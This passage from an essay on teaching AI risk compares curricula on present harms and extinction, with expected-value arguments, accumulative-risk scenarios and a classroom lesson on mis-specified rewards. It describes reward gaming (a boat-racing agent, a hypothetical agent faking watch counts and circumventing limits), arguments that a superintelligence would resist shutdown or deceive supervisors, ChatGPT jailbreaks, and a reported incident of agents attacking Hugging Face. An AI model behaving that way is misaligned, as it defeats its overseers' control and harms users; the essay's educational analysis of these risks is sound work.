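The thesis is less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs. A system could do damage from inside the company that built it, before it became a product, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can keep such systems under control with better safeguards, but slow adoption does not guarantee that they will. Some critics instead question why the thesis is popular. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong,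 attributes this mainly to wishful thinking. This is no better an objection than tracing fear of AI to eugenics.

The thesis justifies spending most of a course on present harms. As the law-review site Jotwell points out, it gives no reason to oppose laws against deepfakes or environmental damage. But it does not justify leaving catastrophe out of the course. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad people are researching them.

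### A school guide and a university course

The Kapor Foundation's guide is for teachers of any subject whose pupils are about five to eighteen. Bender is one of its advisers. White and colleagues want pupils to examine AI through "an explicit racial and social justice lens", and divide the material into six parts: who makes AI, how people and technology affect each other, AI's effects on society, pupils' own use of it, data, and ways to reduce harm. Each part lists questions and suggested readings, and most of the resource lists include ready-made lessons, such as an introduction to algorithmic bias and an exercise in which pupils sort data by how private it is.

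The questions go well beyond the 2026 framework, which has little on surveillance or war. Pupils ask which communities have suffered most from surveillance, how armies use AI, who profits from AI companies and why the law does so little to restrain them. A teacher could build a lesson on concentration of power from these questions alone. The guide shows that a course can leave out extinction and still be very critical of the industry.

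None of the questions is about extinction or loss of control. The clearest reference to extinction is a New York Times report on the 2023 statement, which the guide lists in the part about who makes AI, right after an investor's essay, *AI Will Save the World*. The same list includes an article on the racist foundations of the "tech elite's" ideologies. A pupil could learn from these readings that industry leaders have warned of extinction, and that critics distrust them, without learning why anyone thinks extinction could happen.

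Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi's course on ethical and responsible AI at Columbia University is for people who may build AI systems. It grew partly out of her research on predicting premature birth and other complications of pregnancy. Most patients in the data were White and about a quarter were African American. The model did not perform well on the African American patients, and the researchers had to correct its results afterwards. Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes the course's case studies on criminal risk scores, contact tracing and medical diagnosis. Students also learn techniques for finding and reducing bias, protecting privacy and building models whose results people can explain.

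The exercise that causes the most debate is about two meanings of fairness. Group fairness requires, for example, that an employer hire men and women at equal rates. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants get similar treatment, whatever their sex. The two can conflict, which students usually don't expect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 40 jobs, and the 40 highest test scores belong to 30 men and 10 women. If the employer hires by score, men are three times as likely as women to get a job. If it hires 20 of each, ten men lose their places to women with lower scores. Some students defend equal rates as a remedy for past discrimination, and others think fairness means judging each person individually. Salleb-Aouissi tells them the right choice often depends on the context.

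She leaves less room for debate about extinction. In a summer class of 32, several students asked whether AI might become sentient, harm humanity or escape human control. "We don't need to worry about some future superintelligence to see AI causing harm," she replied, then discussed biased hiring, discriminatory lending and face recognition that fails for people with darker skin. Her reply was true but didn't answer the students' question. She could have given them Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting people to stay in control, and let them debate those reasons as they had debated fairness.

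## The case for giving extinction a central place

When Salleb-Aouissi's students asked whether AI might escape human control, she moved on to biased hiring. People who want extinction at the centre of a course would have kept discussing the question, because if the answer is yes, nothing else on the syllabus could matter as much. Most educators who have written about schools want pupils to learn about human extinction as one topic among several. Putting it first requires a further argument about how much is at stake.

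### Educators who want extinction in the curriculum

*Science education at a time of existential risk* (Reiss, 2023), Reiss's presidential address to the Association for Science Education, made a modest version of this case to British science teachers. It discusses seven possible threats to humanity's existence: asteroid impacts, climate change, AI, genetically modified organisms, pandemics, nuclear war and the collapse of ecosystems. Reiss follows Bostrom, who considers AI the most likely of all such threats to cause human extinction. A superintelligence might achieve its goals more easily without people, or it might let people survive only for as long as it wants, as humans now do with gorillas.

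Reiss considers some of the seven threats more serious than others. He says fears about genetically modified crops have receded, and he doubts that a pandemic could kill most of humanity. A class could learn a lot from arguing about which threats belong on such a list.

Reiss gives two reasons for teaching existential risks. One is that they may engage pupils in ordinary science. Pupils who find projectiles dull may be interested in what happens when asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth, which involves the same mechanics. Reiss has no such example for AI, and it is hard to think of any school physics that pupils would learn from a lesson on superintelligence. Probability might be a better fit, since arguments about AI risk use it so often.

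Reiss's other reason is that humanity, politicians included, can't begin to deal with these threats until more people understand them. This applies to AI at least as well as to asteroids. But he also sees a danger in adding more and more to the science curriculum, and asks only that it cover these threats more than it does now.

In *Technology Education and Existential Risk*, Markus Stoor of Umeå University in Sweden makes a stronger claim about the topic's importance but is more cautious about teaching it. Sweden's national curriculum already requires technology teachers to cover technology's effects on society, with biofuels and munitions among the examples. Stoor treats human extinction as the most extreme of these effects. Teachers normally accept that they cannot cover everything important, but he thinks this might not hold in an extreme situation, and nobody can put an upper limit on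 how much extinction matters.

Stoor, one of the few education researchers to call the stakes potentially unlimited, distinguishes direct teaching, which mentions existential risk, from indirect teaching, which chooses its content with the risk in mind but never mentions it. A teacher using the indirect approach might explain how nuclear weapons changed the world, or how governments sped up the development of solar power, so that pupils learn that technology can transform society and that people can steer it. Stoor leans towards this approach. Some experts on superintelligence hold their views with more certainty than the evidence allows, and he worries that a premature lesson could make the subject political and do more harm than good. Pupils who hear about extinction without learning how people might prevent it could also become sad, or dismiss it.

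Stoor also wanted to know whether pupils find the ethical idea behind existential risk reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends humanity's future. Stoor put a version of this comparison to pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Swedish international school, just before a lecture by an expert on existential risk. Of the 93 who received the question first, 47 said the death of the last survivors would be much worse than the war, 23 thought the two comparable, 15 considered the war much worse, and 8 gave no usable answer.

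The result suggests that teenagers can follow the idea and that many accept it. We can't generalize it to all Swedish teenagers, because the school had high-achieving pupils with well-educated parents. Stoor had also planned to compare answers before and after the lecture, but many pupils filled in the second questionnaire too early, so he could not say whether the lecture changed anyone's mind.

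In 2020, the journal *Educational Philosophy and Theory* published a short exchange on the choice between threats. It began with *The Armageddon Club*, an editorial by the education philosopher Michael Peters on education for the future of humanity. The journal printed at least eight replies, including *Armageddon and pedagogy of terror*. Darrell Rowbottom, a philosopher of probability at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, wrote another, *Which threats to humanity should we teach about?* (2020), which turned to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

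Under the maximin rule in decision theory, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A teacher who followed it would prepare pupils for extinction however improbable it was. But maximin would not help the teacher choose between a lesson on AI and one on asteroids, since everyone dies in the worst case of both. To compare them, the teacher needs probabilities, and the usual rule for using those is expected value, which means multiplying how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is.

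### The argument from stakes

The main argument for giving extinction a central place rests on expected value. If an outcome is bad enough, even a small probability of it outweighs many smaller, certain harms. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) concludes that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value".

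The philosopher John Broome applies the same reasoning to climate change in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, where he warns against attending only to what will probably happen. He sympathises with climate scientists who avoid talking about extinction because their opponents would call them extremists. A teacher might hesitate to raise extinction from AI for the same reason, but Broome's point is that such hesitation has no bearing on how much the danger matters.

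A calculation makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose that the value of a lesson topic is the probability of the harm, times the number of people affected, times the share of the harm that an informed public would avert. All the numbers here are invented:

- Biased decisions: 1 × 10 million × 0.00001 = 100
- Extinction: 0.01 × 8 billion × 0.000001 = 80

In this example, biased decisions are certain to happen and affect 10 million people, while extinction has a 1% probability and would affect all 8 billion people alive. An informed public spares one in 100,000 of the people affected by biased decisions, or 100 people. It reduces the probability of extinction by only a millionth of that 1%, but this still saves an expected 80 lives.

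The two results are close, so bias narrowly wins. The table changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Biased decisions | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 |
| Extinction has a probability of 5% | 100 | 400 |
| Extinction has a probability of 0.1% | 100 | 8 |
| Biased decisions affect 100 million people | 1,000 | 80 |
| An informed public averts ten times as much of the extinction risk | 100 | 800 |
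| An informed public averts ten times as much bias | 1,000 | 80 |

The ranking changes when the probability of extinction passes 1.25%. Two teachers who put that probability at 1% and 2% would therefore prioritize different topics in their courses, even if they agreed about everything else. The share of harm averted is even harder to estimate. There is no good way to measure how much public understanding reduces the probability of extinction, so a supporter of either topic can make it rank first by raising or lowering the estimate tenfold.

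The formula also ignores how badly each person suffers, so it counts someone who loses a loan the same as someone who dies. If a death is a hundred times as bad as a typical biased decision, extinction scores 8,000 in the same units and ranks far above bias. This is the best reply to anyone who thinks the invented numbers rank bias above extinction. The ranking is still guesswork, though, because the probability of extinction could also be a hundred times lower.

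### How much the future adds

The calculation above counts only people alive today. Bostrom and other longtermists also count the people who would never be born, which makes the other numbers almost irrelevant. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10 million billion lives. With the same 1% and the same millionth, the extinction lesson now scores 100 million, against 100 for the lesson on bias. The two lessons would score the same even if the probability of extinction were only one in 100 million.

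Some philosophers take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. In a well-known puzzle, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a vast reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he returns with printed extracts from Bostrom and two other longtermists, and bases his case on the billion years the Earth will probably remain habitable. Anyone who would refuse the mugger's original request needs a reason to accept this one.

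Many campaigners can answer that they don't believe the probability is tiny. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% is no more a victim of Pascal's mugging than someone who wears a seat belt. But a high estimate is a problem for arguments that rely on a vast future. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) reports David Thorstad's surprising conclusion that people who want to reduce existential risk should stop trying to convince others that it is already high.

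Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive about four more centuries, not ten million. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that figure to five. If the constant risk were 1%, it would raise the figure from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, which is worth a lot but isn't astronomical. To justify the enormous numbers, a longtermist has to argue that the danger is high now and will fall to almost nothing later. Perhaps it will, but a teacher who relies on the vast future would have to defend both claims.

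Attitudes to risk can reverse the conclusion. A long future might contain terrible suffering as well as happiness, and some decision theories give extra weight to the worst possibilities. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) examines an argument of this kind, on which strong precaution could even include hastening human extinction. Most people will conclude that such an argument has a false premise. They can reasonably conclude the same about a formula that implies every other subject in the timetable is worthless.

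Teachers don't need arguments about the far future to take extinction seriously. The deaths of the 8 billion people alive today, including everyone the pupils know, would be reason enough to discuss it. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts that many people care only about the near future or their own communities, and asks how much could still be done about such threats.

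### Objections to putting extinction first

Estimates of extinction risk from AI are unreliable. Stoor explains that geologists can estimate the risk from volcanoes and asteroids because rocks preserve a long record of past eruptions and impacts. No comparable record exists for an AI system that escapes human control. Cremer and Kemp go further and consider methods based on expected value hard to justify under this much uncertainty.

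Supporters reply that a teacher who leaves extinction out is also guessing, with no better grounds than anyone else, that its probability is too low or that pupils could gain too little from the lesson. This is a good argument against leaving the topic out completely, but a much weaker one for making it central, because a ranking that changes between 1% and 2% is a poor reason to commit most of a course to either side. Pupils would also learn more from the first hour on extinction than from the tenth, so even a teacher who accepts the whole calculation should leave some time for other topics.

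A more serious objection is that extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Thorstad makes a related complaint about charity. According to Vanderbilt University, billions that donors once gave to causes such as global health now go to hypothetical threats to humanity's existence, and he suggests that some of that money might do more good where it was. Supporters answer that extinction would also kill the people who suffer most from present harms. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. Biased decisions tend to fall on people who were already worse off. The formula counts a harm to them the same as a harm to anyone else, but a teacher can give their interests extra weight without making a mathematical mistake.

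When asked what pupils can do about superintelligence, proponents usually reply that pupils have long careers ahead of them. *Teaching secondary school students about the most pressing issues*, a proposal on a forum for effective altruists, describes secondary pupils as a promising group for this reason and recommends textbooks and courses on the main threats to humanity's long-term future. Two Stanford professors have taught a course on human extinction with a similar purpose. One of them, the global health researcher Stephen Luby, said in Stanford University's *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* that a university training future leaders should take these problems seriously.

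The reply about careers is weaker if AGI is a few years away than if it is decades away, because a fourteen-year-old will still be at school or university when people make the important decisions. Those who expect AGI soon must instead rely on pupils as voters and campaigners, and on their influence over their parents. But Stoor mentions an argument that the general public isn't the most important group to inform.

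### What the campaigns want people to understand

The organisations that campaign on extinction disagree with that last point because they think public pressure could stop the companies. They mostly address adults, but teachers looking for material on the subject will soon come across theirs.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, aims to steer powerful technology "away from extreme large-scale risks", according to the mission statement Reiss quotes. In October 2025 it released a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. The institute wants people to know that several leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and that society is entitled to refuse.

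PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international treaty to pause work on the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe and bring them under democratic control. Its members stress that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a system will do what people intend. They also want to persuade the public that a pause is practical. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. PauseAI replies that specialised chips are the equivalent, because training the largest systems takes huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. How well a treaty would work depends largely on who is right, and on whether smaller developers can catch up using fewer chips.

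The bleakest message comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue in roughly four steps:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and cannot fully explain the result.
2. Training a system to succeed gives it something like aims, but they may not be the ones its makers wanted. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people invented sweeteners without calories.
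3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would want resources and would not want anyone to switch it off. It would kill people because they were in its way, without needing to hate them.
4. Engineers usually learn from failure. Here the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every country must stop trying to build superintelligent AI. Their argument covers the half of the problem that the school framework omits, which is that a system could prevent people from correcting it. The first step of the argument is the least controversial, and the others are much harder to establish. A system might end up with slightly wrong aims that people could live with. Engineers might also learn enough from the failures of weaker systems before dangerous ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both possibilities, and are far more certain than most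 of the researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Employees of AI companies joined the campaigning in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*. The title implies that people can control how fast the most advanced systems develop. This idea is more limited than a ban and easier to teach, because a class can discuss who should set the pace without first deciding whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

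### Courses on catastrophic risk

Many courses include extinction without making AI the main threat. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University in Hong Kong offers free online self-learning course on AI* describes a course on global risks that covers the danger that powerful AI systems will have values that differ from human ones, alongside environmental and scientific risks. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a weekly reading course that reaches unaligned AI in week 4, after risks from biotechnology.

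Similar material exists for schools. Share My Lesson's *SHIC level 4*, an activity for American pupils of about 14 to 18, covers extreme climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and promises to teach them how to reduce "the chances of the apocalypse". TOK Resource's *Existential Threats*, written for the Theory of Knowledge course in the International Baccalaureate, also gives extinction plenty of room but differs on what would cause it. It suggests that AGI may not be the most pressing issue, and that existing, narrower AI systems pose the immediate existential risk.

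The clearest example of a course centred on advanced AI is a reading group run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets out the plan for that summer. Participants could first study the basics of machine learning at their own pace. They then met weekly for eight weeks in small groups with a teaching assistant, and had no homework.

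| Week | Topic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trends and timelines | How fast AI is improving, and forecasts of AGI |
| 2 | Outer alignment | Systems that do what their designers rewarded instead of what they wanted |
| 3 | Inner alignment | Systems that learn the wrong goal, or only pretend to share the designers' goal |
| 4 | Threat models | Power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and a gradual loss of human influence |
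| 5 | Control and oversight | Ways to supervise systems that may be untrustworthy or more capable than their supervisors |
| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | Looking inside a system, and testing one that may notice the test |
| 7 | Governance and liability | Compensation law, export controls on chips and other tools for regulators |
| 8 | Research and careers | How to do safety research and find work in the field |

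Only week 4 is mainly about how a catastrophe might happen. Extinction is central as the reason to study the rest, but most of the time goes to how systems go wrong and what engineers and lawmakers can do about it. This is a better design than eight weeks of disaster scenarios. It also answers the objection about leverage, at least for MIT students, who could be working on these problems within a couple of years.

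The *AGI Strategy* course from BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that prepares people for work on AI safety, is even more practical. Participants imagine how AGI could go well, trace the steps by which it could lead to a catastrophe, and look for points where someone could intervene. They finish by planning what they might do themselves. The method would also suit a present harm such as fraud. A class could trace how a criminal clones a voice, finds a victim and collects the money, and ask who could have stopped the fraud at each step.

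None of MAIA's eight topics is surveillance, disinformation or bias, though some of the content comes close. Week 2 could easily include a hiring system that learned to prefer men because its designers rewarded it for copying past decisions, and a lawyer could use the same compensation law against a company whose face-recognition tool caused a wrongful arrest. The omission does little harm in a voluntary group whose members chose the subject and can study AI ethics elsewhere. But if a school copied the plan for its only AI course, pupils would learn why a future system might deceive its makers and have no lesson on the recommendation systems they use every day.

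## The case for teaching both as one subject

Supporters of a joint course think teachers can avoid gaps like the one in MAIA's plan, because present harms and existential risks often have the same causes. Companies train systems they cannot fully explain, and reward them for results that only roughly match what people want. A lesson on either of these causes would cover both subjects.

Some supporters claim only that present harms and existential risk have the same causes. Others also argue that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. A teacher can accept the first claim without accepting the second, which needs much more evidence.

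### One field or two

Häggström thinks that AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis, and that large language models have made the continuity between them easier to see. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had bypassed its safeguards to get racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who told people worried about racist AI and people worried about murderous AI that they had the same problem: "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs."

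Häggström also has a political reason for bringing the fields together. He describes a third camp, the AI accelerationists, who mainly fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. He sees the other two camps as natural allies against them, since both want companies to proceed with caution. Other people have grouped the camps differently. At a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, argued on the same side against Bengio and Tegmark. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists.

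An alliance between people worried about existential risk and people worried about present harms is a weak reason to teach the two as one subject, because people can support the same law for very different reasons. Pupils should also hear the accelerationists' case, since delaying a useful medical system does harm too.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a better argument, about research rather than politics. They compare their broad definition of AI safety with its main rival, which limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. They ask which definition better explains what existing projects have in common and which would do more to reduce harm.

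Supporters of teaching both as one subject think it is a mistake to define AI safety as only the prevention of catastrophe. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing systems, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both, so a researcher who studies only the bomb instructions misses part of the explanation. The narrow definition also gives work on catastrophe automatic priority over work on present harms, even where the latter would prevent more harm.

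Under the broad definition, work on catastrophe gets priority only if its merits justify it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it would not deserve priority over other work. Many safety researchers would disagree, and they could do so while accepting the definition. A teacher who agrees that AI safety is a single field therefore still has to decide how many of ten hours to spend on extinction.

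### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defends the more ambitious claim. She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. One is decisive risk, the possibility that a single sudden, large-scale event causes it. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off, and uses the atoms in their bodies for more paperclips.

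An accumulative risk has no such moment. Smaller disruptions build up and interact until society is too fragile to recover from an event that it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may be irreversible. To show how it might happen with AI, she imagines the world of 2040. Her scenario includes manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. A simplified chain for a class, with a power cut as the final shock, might run as follows:

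1. Disinformation: convincing fakes and personalised propaganda become so common that people can no longer tell a real recording of a minister from an invented one.
2. Surveillance: the government uses AI to watch its citizens. Some of them resist, so it watches more closely. People who think someone may be watching become careful about what they say.
3. Weakened institutions: voters stop trusting election results and official advice, while officials hear less honest criticism. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
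4. Shock: criminals use a network of hijacked household devices to attack the power grid. Payments fail, then food deliveries. Many people ignore the emergency instructions because they assume the broadcast is fake.
5. Collapse: each failure causes others, and no institution has enough trust or capacity left to restore order.

Kasirzadeh borrows this approach from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through connections and grows through feedback. Once it passes a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Step 2 contains a feedback loop, because surveillance causes resistance, which causes more surveillance.

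Pupils can find present examples of the first two steps. The last step is much harder to defend. Countries have recovered from wars, epidemics and revolutions, so the argument needs a reason why this collapse would be permanent and worldwide. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold, and she accepts that many social harms have no existential implications. She describes a possible route to catastrophe but does not estimate its probability.

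Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people notice what is happening to them and organise, strike, vote and change the law. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens resisting surveillance. But in her scenario their resistance only leads to more surveillance, which is the pattern Jedlička criticises.

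He thinks that just expecting extremely powerful AI could set off major social conflict before anyone builds it. His objection is a reason to think the chain is less predictable, but not that the future is safer. It also suggests a good classroom exercise, in which pupils say at each step who could break the chain and what might stop them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe in which AI systems replace people as workers, makers of culture and eventually officials. Companies and governments have usually had some reason to look after people because they depended on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. That reason weakens as they come to depend on people less. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without any single breakthrough in AI or any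 system turning hostile.

The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they prepare pupils to look for different things. Kasirzadeh's chain starts with damage, while disempowerment can start with improvements, such as cheaper goods, better films and faster replies from the tax office. A state run mostly by AI might provide excellent services and still leave its citizens with no way to change its direction. Pupils who have learned to look only for bias, fakes and leaks could miss this, because most people might be happy with the changes at each stage.

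*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both arguments under the heading "gradual loss of control". It describes one path in which AI takes so many jobs that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The heading could mislead a class, because every system in that scenario might do what its owner wants.

Jedlička's objection applies here too, perhaps with more force. People who are losing their incomes have strong reasons to resist, and while they still have votes they can demand a share of the wealth that machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable, and they call for research, regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. But how plausible someone finds the scenario depends heavily on whether they expect democracies to react in time.

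### How much the research overlaps

If present harms and existential risks have the same causes, the researchers who study them should be working on some of the same problems. Three studies have checked this by examining large numbers of papers.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what AI safety research is about. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail when some of their training pictures are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk.

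Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests, but their method favours that result. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics and engineering, so searching for it would have found many papers on reliability. They also left out most preprints and all internet forums, where much of the writing about existential risk appears. Their study is good evidence that published safety research includes a lot of everyday engineering, but poor evidence about what most worries the people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

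For their study of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Of the papers that remained, 609 (9.5%) contained keywords from both lists.

Their evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker than it first appears. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. For the best-connected 5%, it was 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. Most research networks depend heavily on a few very productive people, and this one seems to depend on them only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

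A better sign of separation is how many pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps. The share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which suggests the two fields are only partly separated.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how papers on AI ethics and AI safety treat each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, up to July 2025. A language model scored almost all of them on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 built a real connection between them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety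 papers to attack.

The 95.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether a paper's silence was deliberate. A paper on blurred photographs that never mentions discrimination counts as disengaged, even though its writers may have had nothing to say about it. The smaller categories are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement was not fully independent.

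They also compared the problems each field studies and found more in common there. The table shows some of the shared problems, with a typical question from each field.

| Shared problem | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Can someone whom a system has refused a loan understand the reason and act on it? | Which mechanisms inside the model produce its behaviour? |
| Tests | Does a good score mean fair results? | Does a good score mean the system is reliable and controllable? |
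| Training data | Did people agree to this use of their work? | What has the model memorised? |
| Changed conditions | Is the system still fair to a new group of users? | Does it still work? |
| Human values | Whose values should it follow? | How can it learn them from people's feedback? |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. In this collection, only ethics papers dealt with face recognition and the right to challenge an automated decision, and only safety papers dealt with hidden "backdoors" that change how a model behaves and secret cooperation between AI agents. The 59 papers that connected the fields were mostly about values and rules. None was about making systems robust, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers were.

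The two fields therefore overlap more in their questions than in their researchers. A teacher planning a joint course can use research from both fields on explanations, tests and values, but will find few papers that combine the two fields. Collusion between AI agents and police use of face recognition still need separate lessons.

### A lesson on rewarding the wrong thing

The easiest shared cause to teach is a system that a company rewards for something measurable, which stands in for what people really want. Pupils can start with a video feed. The company would like viewers to enjoy themselves, but enjoyment is hard to measure, so it rewards the system for minutes watched. Suppose the feed has to choose between two videos (the numbers are invented):

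| Video | Minutes watched, on average | Viewers who are glad they watched |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 4 | 80% |
| Angry quarrel | 9 | 30% |

The feed recommends the quarrel because it scores nine minutes to the guitar lesson's four. The pupils have to find a better reward. One might suggest multiplying the minutes by the share of viewers who are glad. The guitar lesson then scores higher, 3.2 to 2.7.

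The teacher then asks how someone could cheat the new formula. Video makers might beg viewers to press a "glad" button, or the company might show the button only after cheerful videos. Pupils usually see within a few rounds that any measure becomes less reliable once someone tries hard to raise it.

A real example makes a good second stage. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race. Nobody had programmed the system to do this, and it scored higher than human players usually did.

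In the third stage, the video company replaces its feed with a more capable agent that can write software, send messages and run experiments. The agent is told to raise the number of minutes watched. Pupils list what it might try. It could send notifications at midnight, or change the software so that a video playing in an empty room counts as watched. If the company has set a limit on notifications, the agent might look for a way around it.

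Much of the comparison holds. In all three cases, the designers rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted, and a system that was better at raising the score did more damage. People chose the reward, so pupils can ask who was responsible and who should have checked. The comparison also covers the conflict between profit and safety, because minutes watched bring in advertising money.

It stops holding when the lesson reaches loss of control. Engineers can change a feed's formula in an afternoon, and if they leave a harmful one in place, the reason is usually commercial. The argument about loss of control says that the system itself could prevent the change. That requires several further premises:

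- Training has given the system something like a lasting aim, which it also pursues in situations its designers did not foresee.
- It can plan far enough ahead to work out that a correction would stop it from achieving that aim.
- It has the skill and access to avoid correction, for instance by deceiving its supervisors or copying itself to another computer.
- The people in charge do not notice in time, or cannot stop it when they do.

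A teacher should say that the feed is not evidence for any of these. OpenAI's agents went well beyond what the company intended when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that is still some way from a system that nobody can stop. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention the same difficulty in research. We can learn about future systems from experiments on present ones only if the two are similar enough, and that depends on the case.

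The accumulative argument does not depend on any of the four premises. A feed that rewards quarrels could help weaken trust in elections without having any aims. But the argument does not explain how a society that argues more becomes one that cannot recover from a shock. A teacher with two hours could spend the first on the feed and the boat, and the second on the extra premises that each route to catastrophe requires.

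### Courses and a campaign that combine the two

Several university teachers already teach both subjects in one course. CS120, Stanford University's introduction to AI safety, covers ethics and governance alongside the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It includes both the limits of current systems and the risks from future ones. It also has a note on whose views the literature on existential risk reflects. This is sensible because students can study the argument for existential risk and also learn that a fairly narrow group of people developed it.

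The philosopher Eleni Angelou teaches both subjects in one course at the City University of New York, and has listed ways such teaching can fail. A seven-week course in Japan, described in a paper at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, also covers both. These courses are evidence that both subjects fit into one syllabus. Someone would have to compare their students with students who took separate courses to find out whether combining the subjects improves understanding of either.

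Encode, a youth campaign in the United States, has worked on laws addressing both present AI harms and catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms predicting whether a defendant was a risk. Critics feared the algorithms would discriminate against Black and Latino defendants, and voters rejected the measure. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it, but the following year he signed a milder law that Encode had also sponsored, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

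A class could compare the bail measure with SB 1047 without deciding which danger was greater. For each, pupils can ask who would have checked the system, what the public would have learned about it, and who would have borne the consequences of a mistake. A teacher can also point to Revanur's age when pupils assume that nobody will listen to them.

### Objections from both sides

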